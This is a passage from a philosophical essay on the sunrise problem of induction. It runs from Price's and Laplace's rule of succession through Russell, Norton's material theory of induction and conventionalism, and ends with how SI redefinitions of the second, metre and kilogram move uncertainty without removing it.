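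Stigler points out how unusual it was at the time for Price to notice that we cannot use the observation that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it, at least not in the ordinary way. Researchers still make the mistake of testing for a pattern on the same data in which they found it.

A century later the logician W. S. Jevons changed his answer to a similar question. He imagined a person who sees a shark for the first time and notices a small pilot fish with it. In the first edition of his *Principles of Science* he gave even odds that the next shark would also have a pilot fish, which leaves out the first sighting, as Price did. In the second edition he counted that sighting as a success and made the odds 2 to 1. Venn thought that no figure made sense after a single case. One case doesn't settle whether the next fish would have to swim ahead of the shark, at the same distance, in the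 same ocean, and beside the same species of shark. Price has no reply to this. His newcomer has to decide, after one day, to look out for "the sun appeared" and not "a bright disc appeared over that hill".

### What a million returns leave open

Price went on to ask how large the chance of the sun's return is likely to be. For someone who has seen a million returns, he found a probability of 0.5352 that the odds on another are at most 1,600,000 to 1, and a probability of 0.5105 that they are at least 1,400,000 to 1. Both figures are correct, and the true odds are equally likely to be above or below about 1,443,000 to 1.

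In 1767 Price applied these numbers to the tides. Suppose that the tide has come in on time a million times, and that the true odds of this are 1,600,000 to 1 each time. The probability of a million tides without a failure is then about 0.535, so the record does not rule out odds of that size. Yet at those odds we should expect about one failure in the next 1,600,000 tides. A perfect record is therefore compatible with a later failure, and a witness who reports one does not contradict anything that experience has established.

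This directly challenges Hume's idea of a "proof". Price concludes that no finite number of returns could produce certainty, and that uniform experience always leaves some reason to think that events won't always follow the same course. He is right about this, because if the chance is unknown, a run of successes can push its likely value towards 1 but can never show that it equals 1. His argument has a weakness when applied to miracles, because it treats the tide as a kind of lottery, in which a failure needs no cause beyond bad luck.

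Price also warned that his figures assume a person who knows nothing about nature. Someone who has already found nature to be generally regular can reasonably expect much more from one or two trials.

### Laplace's rule

Few people read Bayes's essay. Laplace reached the same method in 1774, apparently on his own. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes Laplace's paper as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, which is reasoning from observed results back to the unknown chances behind them. Laplace also asked the question most people have about the sunrise, which is how probable the next one is.

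A bag holds eleven coins whose chances of landing heads are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Someone takes out a coin without looking, tosses it and gets heads. It can't be the coin that never lands heads, and the coin with a chance of 0.8 is four times as likely to have been drawn as the coin with a chance of 0.2, because it was four times as likely to land heads. If we average the eleven chances, weighting each by its coin's new probability, we get a 0.7 chance of a second head. With 101 coins, in steps of 0.01, we get 0.67. As the steps get smaller, the answer approaches 2/3.

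Laplace's calculation does this for every possible chance at once. For the sunrise, it has four steps:

1. Let *p* be the unknown chance that the sun returns on any given morning. Under the uniform prior, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. If the chance is *p*, and each morning is independent of the others, the probability of *n* returns in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. This is the likelihood.
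3. To get the posterior, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and divide by the total over all values of *p*. That total is the integral of *p*^*n* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). So the posterior density is (*n* + 1)*p*^*n*, a curve that piles up near 1 as *n* grows.
4. If we knew *p*, the probability of another return would be *p*. Since we don't, we average *p* over the posterior. This means integrating *p* × (*n* + 1)*p*^*n* from 0 to 1, and the result is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

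This is the rule of succession for an unbroken run. If only *s* of the *n* trials were successes, the same steps give (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

In *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École normale en 1795*, Laplace describes a shorter derivation in words. We find the probability of the whole run so far, averaged over all the possible chances, and then do the same for a run one event longer. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of the next event. For the sunrise, this is 1/(*n* + 2) divided by 1/(*n* + 1), which is again (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

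Bayes's table gives the same rule without calculus. After *n* successes, the next throw fails only if it lands farther right than all *n* + 1 earlier throws. Each of the *n* + 2 throws is equally likely to land farthest right, so the probability of a failure is 1/(*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule doesn't depend on his assumption that the urn holds infinitely many tickets. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier worked out the case of a finite urn, from which someone draws tickets without putting them back, and got exactly the same rule however many tickets the urn held. Some critics have blamed the problems with Laplace's analysis on the infinite urn, but Zabell says that it can't be the cause, whatever else may be wrong with the analysis.

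### Two answers after one return

After one return of the sun, Price gives a probability of 3/4 that its chance of returning again is better than even, and Laplace gives a probability of 2/3 that it will return the next time. Both figures are correct and follow from the same prior and evidence.

| Returns so far | Probability that the chance of a return is above 1/2 (Price) | Probability of another return (Laplace) |
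|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 2047/2048 | 11/12 |
| 100 | 1 − 1/2^101 | 101/102 |

We can derive the 2/3 from the 3/4. After one return, the probability is 3/4 that the chance of a return is above one half, in which case it averages 7/9. The probability is 1/4 that the chance is below one half, in which case it averages 1/3. Weighting each average by its probability gives 3/4 × 7/9 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 2/3.

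After ten returns, the newcomer can give odds of 2,047 to 1 that the sun is more likely than not to return, but only 11 to 1 that it will return the next day.

The French naturalist Buffon confused the two in a 1777 essay (English translation in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). According to Zabell, he repeated Price's story of the man who sees the sun for the first time almost word for word, without credit. Taking the world to be 6,000 years old, Buffon counted 2,190,000 sunrises and calculated odds of 2^2,189,999 to 1, which he took to be the odds on the next sunrise. He thought each new sunrise doubled the odds, as in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8.

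Buffon applied the same idea to any natural effect with a constant but unknown cause. After thirteen occurrences in a row, he put the odds of another at 8,192 to 1, and after fourteen at 16,384 to 1. He thought fourteen were enough for "moral certainty", which he set at 10,000 to 1. He based that threshold on mortality tables, which gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day, because men of that age ignore the risk of dying that day. By the rule of succession, thirteen occurrences in a row give odds of only 14 to 1 on another, and it takes 9,999 to reach Buffon's threshold, so a physicist who followed Buffon in trusting a new effect after fourteen trials would be far too confident.

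### Five thousand years of sunrises

Laplace's own sunrise example appears in the *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He put the beginning of recorded history 5,000 years back, which he reckoned as 1,826,213 days, and took the sun to have risen on every one of them. The rule of succession then gives

(1,826,213 + 1)/(1,826,213 + 2) = 1,826,214/1,826,215,

so the odds are 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. The printed version of his 1795 lecture already contains the example, with the odds rounded to 1,826,000 to 1, although he revised that text later, since it cites figures from 1809. Laplace counted every sunrise as a trial. If he had left out the first, as Price did, the odds would have been 1,826,213 to 1.

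Laplace's figure leaves about a one in 1.8 million chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. By Buffon's mortality tables, a man of 56 was about 180 times as likely to die within the day. Most people would think Laplace's odds much too low for the sunrise. Laplace agreed, and added at once that the odds are incomparably higher for anyone who knows what regulates the days and seasons. Zabell thinks this example has perhaps brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote, largely because people quote it without that remark. The calculation counts only the evidence from past sunrises. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan made the same point in 1847 when he called such probabilities "merely minima".

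### What the calculation achieves

As with the coin taken blindly from the box, confidence grows with repetition because a long run of sunrises is strong evidence against a low chance of sunrise. Each sunrise raises the probability of another, but by less each time. The first raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, and the hundredth from 100/101 to 101/102.

So the calculation gives a definite degree of confidence for any number of observed cases. Price, writing in 1765, valued this because it protected against "founding conclusions with more assurance than the number of experiments will warrant".

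In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet wrote that our reason for expecting the sun to rise tomorrow is of the same kind as our reason for expecting not to draw the only black ball from among ten million white ones. Prevost and L'Huilier objected that the expectation of a sunrise is instinctive, that a child or an animal has it without calculating anything, and that it therefore differs from a fraction in probability theory. Hume would have agreed that a child expects the sunrise without calculating. But Price was trying to work out how strong our expectations ought to be, and the child's instinct has little bearing on that question.

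The calculation is also the kind of demonstration that Hume did not rule out, since it follows mathematically from the record and the assumptions that the next sunrise has a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215. Zabell cites the statistician R. A. Fisher for the view that we can fault the rule only when we apply it to cases that do not meet its assumptions. For the sunrise, the assumptions are that every value of the chance is equally likely at the start and that the chance is the same each morning, whatever happened on earlier mornings. Together they make the order of successes and failures irrelevant, a property called exchangeability. The rule gives a probability only for the next sunrise, and on the same assumptions the probability that the sun will rise every day forever is zero. Anyone who wants a different probability for tomorrow has to reject one of the assumptions or know something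 about the sun besides how often it has risen.

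## Knowing why the sun rises

Hardly anyone who expects the sun tomorrow is as ignorant as Laplace's calculation assumes, and he knew it. Straight after his odds, Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), explained why the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who knows what regulates the days and seasons: such a person sees that "nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". The translators make this regulator the "principal regulator", which sounds like a description of the sun itself. Laplace's French has *principe régulateur*, a regulating principle. (They also dropped a digit from his count of days, so their version bases odds of 1.8 million to 1 on only 182,623 sunrises.)

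Critics often leave this sentence out. William Feller, in a well-known probability textbook, reported the story that Laplace was ready to bet at these odds on the "regular habits of the sun", and joked that another century of regular service should improve them. Feller added that it would take a historical study to find out what Laplace had meant. Zabell did such a study and concluded that Laplace took the calculation much less seriously than people usually imply.

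The omitted sentence fits the rest of Laplace's chapter, where repetition matters because it points to a lasting cause. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, he says, we come to believe that something in its make-up makes heads more likely. But if someone swaps the coin for another before every throw, we can learn nothing about the next throw from the past ones. He also imagines finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". Chance could produce that order as easily as any other, and we would not suspect that someone had arranged the letters if we didn't know the word. Likewise, how strong a run of sunrises is as evidence depends on what else we know.

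Laplace did not say how much greater the number should be. Near the end of the book, in a passage Zabell quotes, he says that we can hardly ever calculate the probability of conclusions reached by such means, though the phenomena they explain may leave no reasonable doubt.

Price had made the same reservation about fifty years earlier. He compared someone who already knows that nature is regular to someone who has often found things of the same sort stored together, and so expects to find more when he finds one. But he thought people had learned of nature's regularity from repeated trials too, so his rules covered this case as well. He also said we have no reason to think that nothing will *ever* interfere with the causes behind a constant course of events. Laplace claimed only that nothing can interfere now, which is enough for a prediction about tomorrow.

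### The laws and the arrangement

Laplace's better-informed person knows some general laws and a particular arrangement of bodies. The laws are that a spinning body keeps spinning unless something acts to stop it, gravity holds the Earth in its orbit, and light travels in straight lines. The arrangement is a planet turning on its axis roughly once every 24 hours, close to a shining star, with nothing large about to hit it.

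The laws of physics alone do not imply that the sun will rise tomorrow. They also hold on the Moon, where the sun rises about once every 29½ Earth days, and on Venus, where it rises in the west about every 117 Earth days. Astronauts on the International Space Station see about sixteen sunrises a day. If a stray planet knocked the Earth out of its orbit tonight, there might be no sunrise tomorrow, even though every law had held.

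Mill relied on this distinction in the 1840s. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, had objected that if a cause were just whatever regularly comes before an effect, night would be the cause of day. Mill answered that day follows night only as long as the sun keeps coming above the horizon. For all we know, he said, the sun could stop rising without breaking the general laws of matter, and then night might last for ever. He therefore counted the sequence of day and night as in some sense accidental, however constant it has been.

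The arrangement also limits the regularity. The Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so for part of each year one pole points away from the sun and the region around it stays in shadow all day. Within the Arctic and Antarctic Circles, this can last for days or months, depending on the latitude. At the poles, the sun rises once a year.

Suppose a traveller who has never heard of the polar night arrives in Utqiaġvik, in northern Alaska, in early August, when the summer's continuous daylight has just ended. By the middle of November she has seen more than a hundred sunrises, one every day, and the rule of succession gives her odds of more than 100 to 1 that the sun will rise the next day. These odds grow with each sunrise, so she is most confident on the last morning before the sun stays down for about 65 days.

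She could learn to expect the polar night by counting sunrises by season. After a few winters she would notice that the sun disappears each November and returns each January. But she would have to think of counting this way, and the first polar night would come without warning. An astronomer can predict the polar night without having lived through one. By about the first century BC, Greek astronomers had worked out from the geometry of a sphere that the night at the pole must last six months, though none of them had been there.

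Counting sunrises would not reveal that the sun will one day stop shining as it does now. The sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium, and in about five billion years it will have used up the hydrogen in its core. It will then swell into a red giant and later shrink to a small, dim remnant. Astronomers know this from nuclear physics and from comparing stars of different ages. Someone who only counted sunrises would think the next one more probable after each sunrise, and so would be most confident just before the sun failed.

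The same fault appears when we predict whether someone will wake up tomorrow, a case where we have good figures. A man of 20 has woken on about 7,300 mornings and a woman of 100 on about 36,500. If we apply the rule of succession to these counts, he is five times as likely as she is not to wake tomorrow. But US Social Security mortality tables imply that his risk of dying within the day is about 1 in 311,000, while hers is about 1 in 1,000. Her risk is higher despite her longer record because ageing is among the causes of death.

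### The prince who had never seen frost

In his chapter on miracles in the *Enquiry*, Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Locke had told a similar story about a king of Siam. When a Dutch ambassador told the king that water in Holland sometimes grew so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant, the king replied that he was now sure the ambassador was lying.

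Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly". All the water the prince had seen was liquid, and Hume points out that the way water behaves as it cools a little gives no sign that it will suddenly turn solid. But Hume also says that ice was not *contrary* to the prince's experience, since he had never seen water in a cold climate. His experience was uniform but covered only one kind of circumstance. He could reasonably demand strong testimony, but he could not be certain what would happen to water in a Russian winter.

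A person who has always lived near the equator is in the same position about the sunrise. In the fifth century BC the Greek historian Herodotus repeated a report that people in the far north slept for six months of the year, but said he did not believe it. The report may have been a garbled account of the polar night.

If the prince made a mistake, it was about which circumstances matter. He had seen water in many rivers, in many people's hands and on many dates, but none of these differences affected whether it was liquid. Temperature did, but he could not have learned this from any number of warm days. His case is the best argument for Laplace's caveat, because a person who knows the cause of a regularity knows what it depends on, and so under what conditions it will stop.

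Yet the same distinction raises a doubt about tomorrow, because tomorrow is also a circumstance in which no one has seen the sun rise. The laws have not changed so far, so we treat the date as irrelevant, as the prince could have treated the choice of river.

### Russell's reply

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, raises this doubt against anyone who explains the sunrise by the Earth's rotation. Something might interfere with the rotation, but Russell is more interested in why the laws of motion should still hold tomorrow. The only reason he finds is that they have held up to now. We have more evidence for these laws than for the sunrise, but it is evidence of the same kind.

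Russell's chicken trusts the farmer who will one day kill it. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped it. A chicken that understood poultry farming would have known why the man brought food, and would have worried more as it grew fatter. This supports Laplace, since knowing the cause would have served the chicken better than its record of meals. But Russell also says that we may be no better off than the chicken when we rely on instinct to tell us that the sun will rise. Knowing the laws of motion does not improve our position if we trust them only because of a longer record of the same sort.

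Russell is right that appealing to laws does not answer Hume, but it does more than add past cases. Physicists have checked the laws of motion against pendulums, tides, spinning tops, comets and artillery, at many temperatures and latitudes. A law that has held in such varied conditions is much less likely to depend on some unnoticed local condition, as the prince's belief about water did. This variety is a gain for anyone who already accepts that past cases are evidence about future ones. Russell thought we must either accept that principle for its "intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations about the future.

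### Norton: facts in place of a universal rule

Russell's choice assumes that every inference from experience relies on one general principle. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), the philosopher of science John D. Norton denies that there is such a principle. Under his material theory of induction, each inductive inference is justified by facts about its own subject matter, and no rule of induction applies everywhere.

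His standard example is the metal bismuth. Some samples melt at 271 °C, and a chemist may infer that all samples do, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same melting point. There are exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. The same argument about wax would be bad, because "wax" names many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, so the form cannot explain why the first is good. Norton's 2025 summary of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* adds the case of Marie Curie, who prepared one sample of radium chloride and inferred that the crystals of every other sample would be like it. Nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals justified her inference from one sample to all.

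Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases thousands of instances without an exception count for very little. He said that whoever could answer would know more of the philosophy of logic "than the wisest of the ancients". Norton answers that it depends on the facts of the subject. In the sunrise case, these are facts about the Earth's spin, its tilt and the sun. They explain why a hundred daily sunrises up to the middle of November are a good reason to expect another in Ecuador but a bad reason to expect another in Utqiaġvik.

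Norton requires the licensing facts to be true. Alexander Jackson objected that eighteenth-century astronomers would then have had no licence for predictions based on Newton's laws, which are not exactly true. Norton replies that general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity, reproduces Newton's results where gravity is weak, as in the cases those astronomers studied. Jackson also asked whether people who know no science have any warrant for inferring that night will follow day. Norton declines to speculate about them, because his theory concerns how statements support one another, not what people believe.

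This leaves out nearly everyone who has ever expected a sunrise. Job de Grefte argues that the material theory commits its supporters to externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of. If so, an ancient farmer was justified in expecting the sun because the Earth was turning steadily, even though he thought it stood still. Norton does not accept that his theory commits him to externalism. In any case, Laplace's point was about someone who knows the regulating principle, and it is hard to see how unknown facts could raise the odds anyone should give.

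### What supports the facts?

The astronomer's facts about the Earth and the sun go beyond what people have observed, so they need inductive support themselves, which requires further facts, and so on. John Worrall and Tom Kelly both pressed this objection in 2010. Kelly asks us to imagine the moment before anyone had learned anything by induction, when people knew only the particular things they had observed. Their first induction would have needed a fact to license it, but nothing they knew was general enough.

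Norton answers that investigators can provisionally adopt a general claim that would, if true, justify the inference they want. They must then find independent evidence for the claim or give up the inference. He compares this to building an arch, where a temporary frame holds up the stones until they are all in place and can support one another.

His most relevant example comes from astronomy. For most of history nobody could measure the distances to the planets directly. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, inferred them by assuming that the spheres carrying the planets were packed together without gaps, but they never found independent evidence for this. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the sun also yielded distances, and it later gained support from many sources, most notably Newton's mechanics. Copernican astronomy in turn provided important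 evidence for Newton's mechanics.

That is a circle, and Julien Tricard has objected that a claim can support another only if it already has support itself. In his 2025 replies to critics of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton points to the many pairs of scientific claims that support each other. He considers a circle harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided, and he thinks scientists routinely deal with both problems by revising a claim or looking for more evidence.

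In his latest statement, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference (Reply by the Author)* (2026), Norton concedes that he has no short proof that the whole structure is sound. He compares this tangled network to a vast building of arches and vaults by many designers, with no two parts the same. The only way to find out whether it will stand is to inspect it part by part. No one person could do this, but scientists can do it together, and they have a strong motive, because anyone who found an unsupported part of a mature science could become its next Einstein. He takes the long stability of such sciences as powerful evidence that they contain no such part.

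Hume would ask what this stability tells us about tomorrow. A rival physics could agree with ours about everything up to midnight tonight, but predict that the Earth will then stop turning. Norton argues that competition between two theories is unstable, because new evidence that favours one also strengthens its power to support further conclusions. But we won't have evidence that distinguishes these two theories until tomorrow.

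A better reply on Norton's behalf is that the rival conflicts with what we know about the conservation of energy. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether showed that, in a very wide class of theories, energy is conserved if the laws do not change with time, so a change in the laws at midnight would generally violate conservation. In a lecture of 1862–63 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found that energy was conserved in each. Defenders of the rival therefore have to reject a law supported by a great deal of evidence from many separate sciences, and they have no independent evidence for the change. This is a good reason to prefer our physics, provided that evidence from before midnight counts for anything afterwards, which is the assumption Hume asked us to justify.

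## Making the regularity true by definition

The physicist's confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow rests on the assumption that evidence from before midnight still counts afterwards. A regularity that could not fail would not need that assumption, and the simplest way to get one is to make it true by definition. If "day" means the interval between one sunrise and the next, then every day must end in a sunrise, just as every bachelor must be unmarried, and no future event could refute that claim.

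The same device could have saved a more famous generalization, that all swans are white. The Roman poet Juvenal used the black swan as a byword for something very rare. In 1697 Dutch sailors under Willem de Vlamingh found black swans on a river in western Australia. A determined European could have replied that whiteness is part of what "swan" means, so the birds were not swans, however much they looked like them. Naturalists instead called them swans and gave up the generalization, but they could have made the other choice without contradicting themselves.

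### Locke, Poincaré and Ayer

Locke gave the classic account of how a word's definition can make a regularity true. He thought we apply the name "gold" to whatever fits our complex idea of a yellow body of a certain weight that we can hammer and melt and that does not evaporate in fire. He called this idea the nominal essence of gold and distinguished it from the real essence, the inner constitution that produces these properties, which he thought nobody knew. Essentialists reply that science has since discovered many real essences. On Locke's account, we sort things by their nominal essences, so all gold must have every property we include in the idea. If the idea includes resistance to fire, for example, a yellow metal that boils away in a furnace is not gold.

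Around 1900, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré saw the same thing happening in physics. When a law has passed enough tests, he observed, scientists may promote it to a principle by adopting conventions that make it true whatever happens. If astronomers found that the stars did not quite obey Newton's law of gravitation, they could say that gravity departs slightly from the law, or they could treat the law as the definition of gravity and attribute the difference to another force. Poincaré thought they would be free to choose, and that convenience would usually decide.

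A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher, extended the idea to all necessary truths in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that they record our determination to use words in a certain way. Suppose someone counts what he takes to be five pairs of objects and gets nine. He will say that he miscounted, that there were never five pairs, or that somebody removed an object while he was counting, but never that twice five is sometimes not ten. If the angles of a triangle that looks Euclidean do not add up to 180 degrees, we conclude that we measured badly or that the triangle is not Euclidean. Ayer thought such truths are certain because we have decided in advance that nothing will count against them. In 1946 he withdrew the suggestion that necessary truths are themselves rules of language, since rules are arbitrary and cannot be true or false, but he still held that necessary truths depend on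 such rules.

Making the regularity true by definition helps explain why "the sun rises every day" sounds undeniable. We partly use the sunrise to count days, so a person who denied the sentence might seem not to know what a day is. The definition also gives an account of "must" that Hume could accept, because it places the necessity in our use of words rather than in the sun.

None of the three thought we could learn what will happen from a definition. Locke called statements of this kind "trifling", and compared the barest of them, such as "gold is gold", to a monkey shifting an oyster from one hand to the other. He added that general statements about substances are mostly trifling if they are certain, and uncertain if they are instructive. Ayer said that necessary truths have no factual content, so "Either some ants are parasitic or none are" is certain but gives no information about ants.

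### Where the old question goes

We can show in a few lines what we lose by making the regularity certain. Let F be a description we can check in advance and G the feature we want to predict. Every F so far has been G. Someone who wants to be sure that the remaining Fs will also be G introduces a new word, F*.

1. By definition, a thing is F* if it is both F and G.
2. So every F* is G. This has a probability of 1, whatever the evidence.
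3. The next F is already F, so it is an F* if it is G, and not otherwise.
4. So the probability that the next F is an F* equals the probability that the next F is G.

Step 2 is as certain as anything in logic, but it applies to the next F only if that F is an F*, and by step 4 this is exactly as doubtful as the original prediction. Giving the old word "F" the new meaning changes nothing, because we then need some other phrase, such as "things that look like F", for what we can recognize beforehand. (Helen Beebee has raised a similar objection to necessary connections in nature.)

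Suppose "day" is defined as a stretch of about 24 hours that begins with one sunrise and ends with another. It is then certain that every day ends in a sunrise. But the stretch that began this morning will be a day only if the sun rises tomorrow. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215, so the chance that this stretch will not be a day is exactly the same.

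If the sun never rose again, "every day ends in a sunrise" would still be true, because there would be no more days to serve as counterexamples. Anyone reassured by it would be confusing it with "there will be another day".

We could drop the 24 hours and let a day be as long as it takes. A late sunrise would then fit the definition, but the definition would be even less informative. In Utqiaġvik, the polar night would fall within a single day about 65 times as long as an ordinary one. The traveller who arrived in August could be sure that this day would end with a sunrise, if it ended at all, but she would still need a lamp for two months.

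Defining swans as white causes little trouble in practice, because we can see a bird's colour as soon as we see its shape. But if a day must by definition be followed by a sunrise, nobody could call today a day until the next morning, because nobody can tell at noon whether the sun will rise again. A tenant who had promised to pay within thirty days would not know on any given day whether that day counted. The word would be useless for making plans, and planning is the main reason for wanting to know whether the sun will rise.

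Locke's story of the king of Siam, who would not believe that water could grow hard, illustrates the same limit. The king could have made liquidity part of the meaning of "water". He would then have been right that water is never hard. The Dutch ambassador would have needed another name for the stuff that covers the canals in winter, but it would still have been hard enough to hold up an elephant.

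### What Poincaré said about phosphorus

Poincaré faced this problem in his argument with the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who held that scientific laws are only conventions. Le Roy took the law that phosphorus melts at 44 °C, for example, to be a definition. He reasoned that if chemists found a substance like phosphorus in every other way but with a different melting point, they would give it another name, and the law would remain true.

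Poincaré answered that laws true by definition would be useless for prediction. When a chemist says that phosphorus melts at 44 °C, he means that any body with all the *other* properties of phosphorus melts at 44 °C. He can therefore identify a sample by its density, say, and predict the temperature at which it will melt, though the prediction might fail. Chemists once took didymium for a single element, but it turned out to be two, neodymium and praseodymium. If the same happened to phosphorus, the textbooks would report that two substances had long shared one name, but a chemist who had relied on the law would still have been wrong about his sample.

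In the derivation's terms, Poincaré insists that the law is about F, not F*. He claims that we can always split a law into a principle, which is true by convention, and a remaining law, which experiment can refute. For the stars, "gravitation obeys Newton's law" becomes the principle, and "gravitation is the only force acting on the stars" is left open to test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jules Henri Poincaré* likewise says that scientists choose the language of a theory by convention, but that convention does not decide whether the theory's predictions agree with the facts.

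Astronomers had already faced such a choice over Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and proposed that unseen matter near the sun was pulling on the planet. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the law so that gravity falls off slightly faster than the square of the distance. If someone had declared Le Verrier's choice correct by definition, Mercury would still have drifted from its predicted place by the same amount, and astronomers would still have had to look for the unseen matter, which they never found. Einstein's theory of gravitation accounted for the drift in 1915.

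### The second and the day

Physicists deliberately make regularities true by definition when they choose units of measurement. Until 1960, the second was defined by the Earth's rotation, as 1/86,400 of the mean solar day, the average time from one noon to the next (International Bureau of Weights and Measures, *Historical perspective*).

While that definition was in force, the mean solar day could not have more or fewer than 86,400 seconds. If the Earth turned more slowly, each second would simply be longer. The Earth did slow down, and astronomers could detect this because anything that kept its old pace would seem to speed up as the second grew longer. In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones showed that the Moon, the Sun, Mercury and Venus had all departed from their predicted positions by amounts proportional to their usual speeds. Either these widely separated bodies had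 changed speed together, or the Earth, which astronomers used as their clock, was rotating unevenly. Quartz clocks, which had become accurate enough in the 1930s to show seasonal variations in the Earth's rotation, supported the same conclusion.

Some forty years earlier, astronomers already suspected that the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation. Poincaré asked what "slowing" could mean if any two rotations last equally long by definition. He answered that the astronomers had tacitly adopted another definition, on which we measure time in whatever way keeps the laws of mechanics simple. They could have kept the old definition, and with it a perfectly steady Earth, by accepting a solar system that speeds up and slows down for no reason.

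In 1960 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), which governs the units of measurement, stopped defining the second by the Earth's rotation and used the Earth's orbit instead. CGPM (1960) divided the length of the solar year at the start of 1900 into 31,556,925.9747 seconds. In 1967 the conference adopted a definition based on atoms. The current definition, which Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission sets out in *Time (the second, s)*, fixes the frequency of a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom at exactly 9,192,631,770 cycles per second.

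So the length of the day became something to measure. According to ancient eclipse records, it has grown by a little under two milliseconds per century, with irregular ups and downs. From 1972 timekeepers added a leap second to the world's clocks whenever the clocks were about to differ from the Earth's rotation by 0.9 seconds, which has happened 27 times. Lately the Earth has sped up, and *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports an estimate that the chance of needing to *remove* a second by 2035 had reached about 30 per cent. On 15 October 2026 the conference voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027 and to let clocks and the Earth drift up to an hour apart.

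Someone who had argued in 1950 that the day must always have 86,400 seconds would have been right, but the argument would not have helped anyone predict any of this. The old definition also had no bearing on whether the Earth would keep turning. If it had stopped, there would have been no new solar day to divide into seconds, though we could still measure time under the present definition.

By definition, the caesium frequency cannot change. But only experiment can show whether caesium clocks agree with one another and stay in step with strontium or ytterbium clocks. If the caesium and strontium frequencies drifted apart, we would have to say that the strontium frequency had changed, until the conference changed the definition. The conference may replace the caesium standard anyway. A future redefinition of the second was on the agenda of its 2026 meeting, as 罗 (2026) notes in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*.

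### The metre and the speed of light

Since 1983, the speed of light in a vacuum has been exactly 299,792,458 metres per second by definition, so no experiment can now give a different figure. From 1889 the metre was the length of a platinum-iridium bar, and from 1960 it was a certain number of wavelengths of orange light from krypton. Under those definitions, physicists could measure the speed of light in metres per second, and they did so until the krypton metre was the largest source of uncertainty. CGPM (1975) recommended the value 299,792,458 metres per second, with an uncertainty of four parts in a billion, or about 1.2 metres per second. CGPM (1983) then redefined the metre as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

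BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) notes that the history of measuring the speed of light ended at this point. It also explains what happens if the chosen number was wrong. The conference fixed the number, not the speed, so an error would appear in the length of the metre. If light began to travel 1 per cent more slowly while clocks and solid objects stayed as they were, it would take longer to cross any object. Surveyors would find that the Eiffel Tower had grown by about three metres, and that every mountain and ruler had grown in proportion. "The speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second" would still be true. Physicists would have to decide whether everything else had grown at once, much as astronomers had to decide whether the whole solar system had changed speed.

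Around the time of the change, Jennings, Drullinger and colleagues measured the speed of red light by multiplying a laser's frequency by its wavelength, which other laboratories had measured against krypton. *The Continuity of the Meter* (1987) gives their result as 299,792,458.6 metres per second, give or take 0.3. This was 0.6 higher than the official value, well within the error of the krypton standard, and it reassured the committee that the new metre would match the old. Because most earlier measurements had used infrared light, the result also tested whether light of different colours travels at the same speed in a vacuum, which the definition assumes but could not make true.

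The kilogram is the clearest case, because the BIPM published the figures. Until 20 May 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition. Physicists had measured the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, to within one part in 100 million. The new definition fixed the numerical value of the Planck constant instead, so that constant's uncertainty dropped to zero and the cylinder's mass acquired an uncertainty of one part in 100 million. According to the BIPM, the uncertainty "is not lost in the new definition, but it moves". Redefining "day" likewise moves Laplace's 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will not rise, without removing it.

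| Definition | True by definition | Open to measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Second, until 1960 | The mean solar day has 86,400 seconds | Whether the Moon, the planets and clocks keep pace with the Earth |
| Second, since 1967 | The caesium frequency is 9,192,631,770 hertz | The length of the day; whether other atoms keep pace with caesium |
| Metre, 1889–1960 | The platinum-iridium bar is one metre long | The speed of light; the wavelengths of krypton light |
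| Metre, since 1983 | Light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second | The length of the bar; whether all colours travel at one speed |
| Kilogram, until 2019 | The cylinder has a mass of one kilogram | The Planck constant |
| Kilogram, since 2019 | The Planck constant has its fixed value | The mass of the cylinder |

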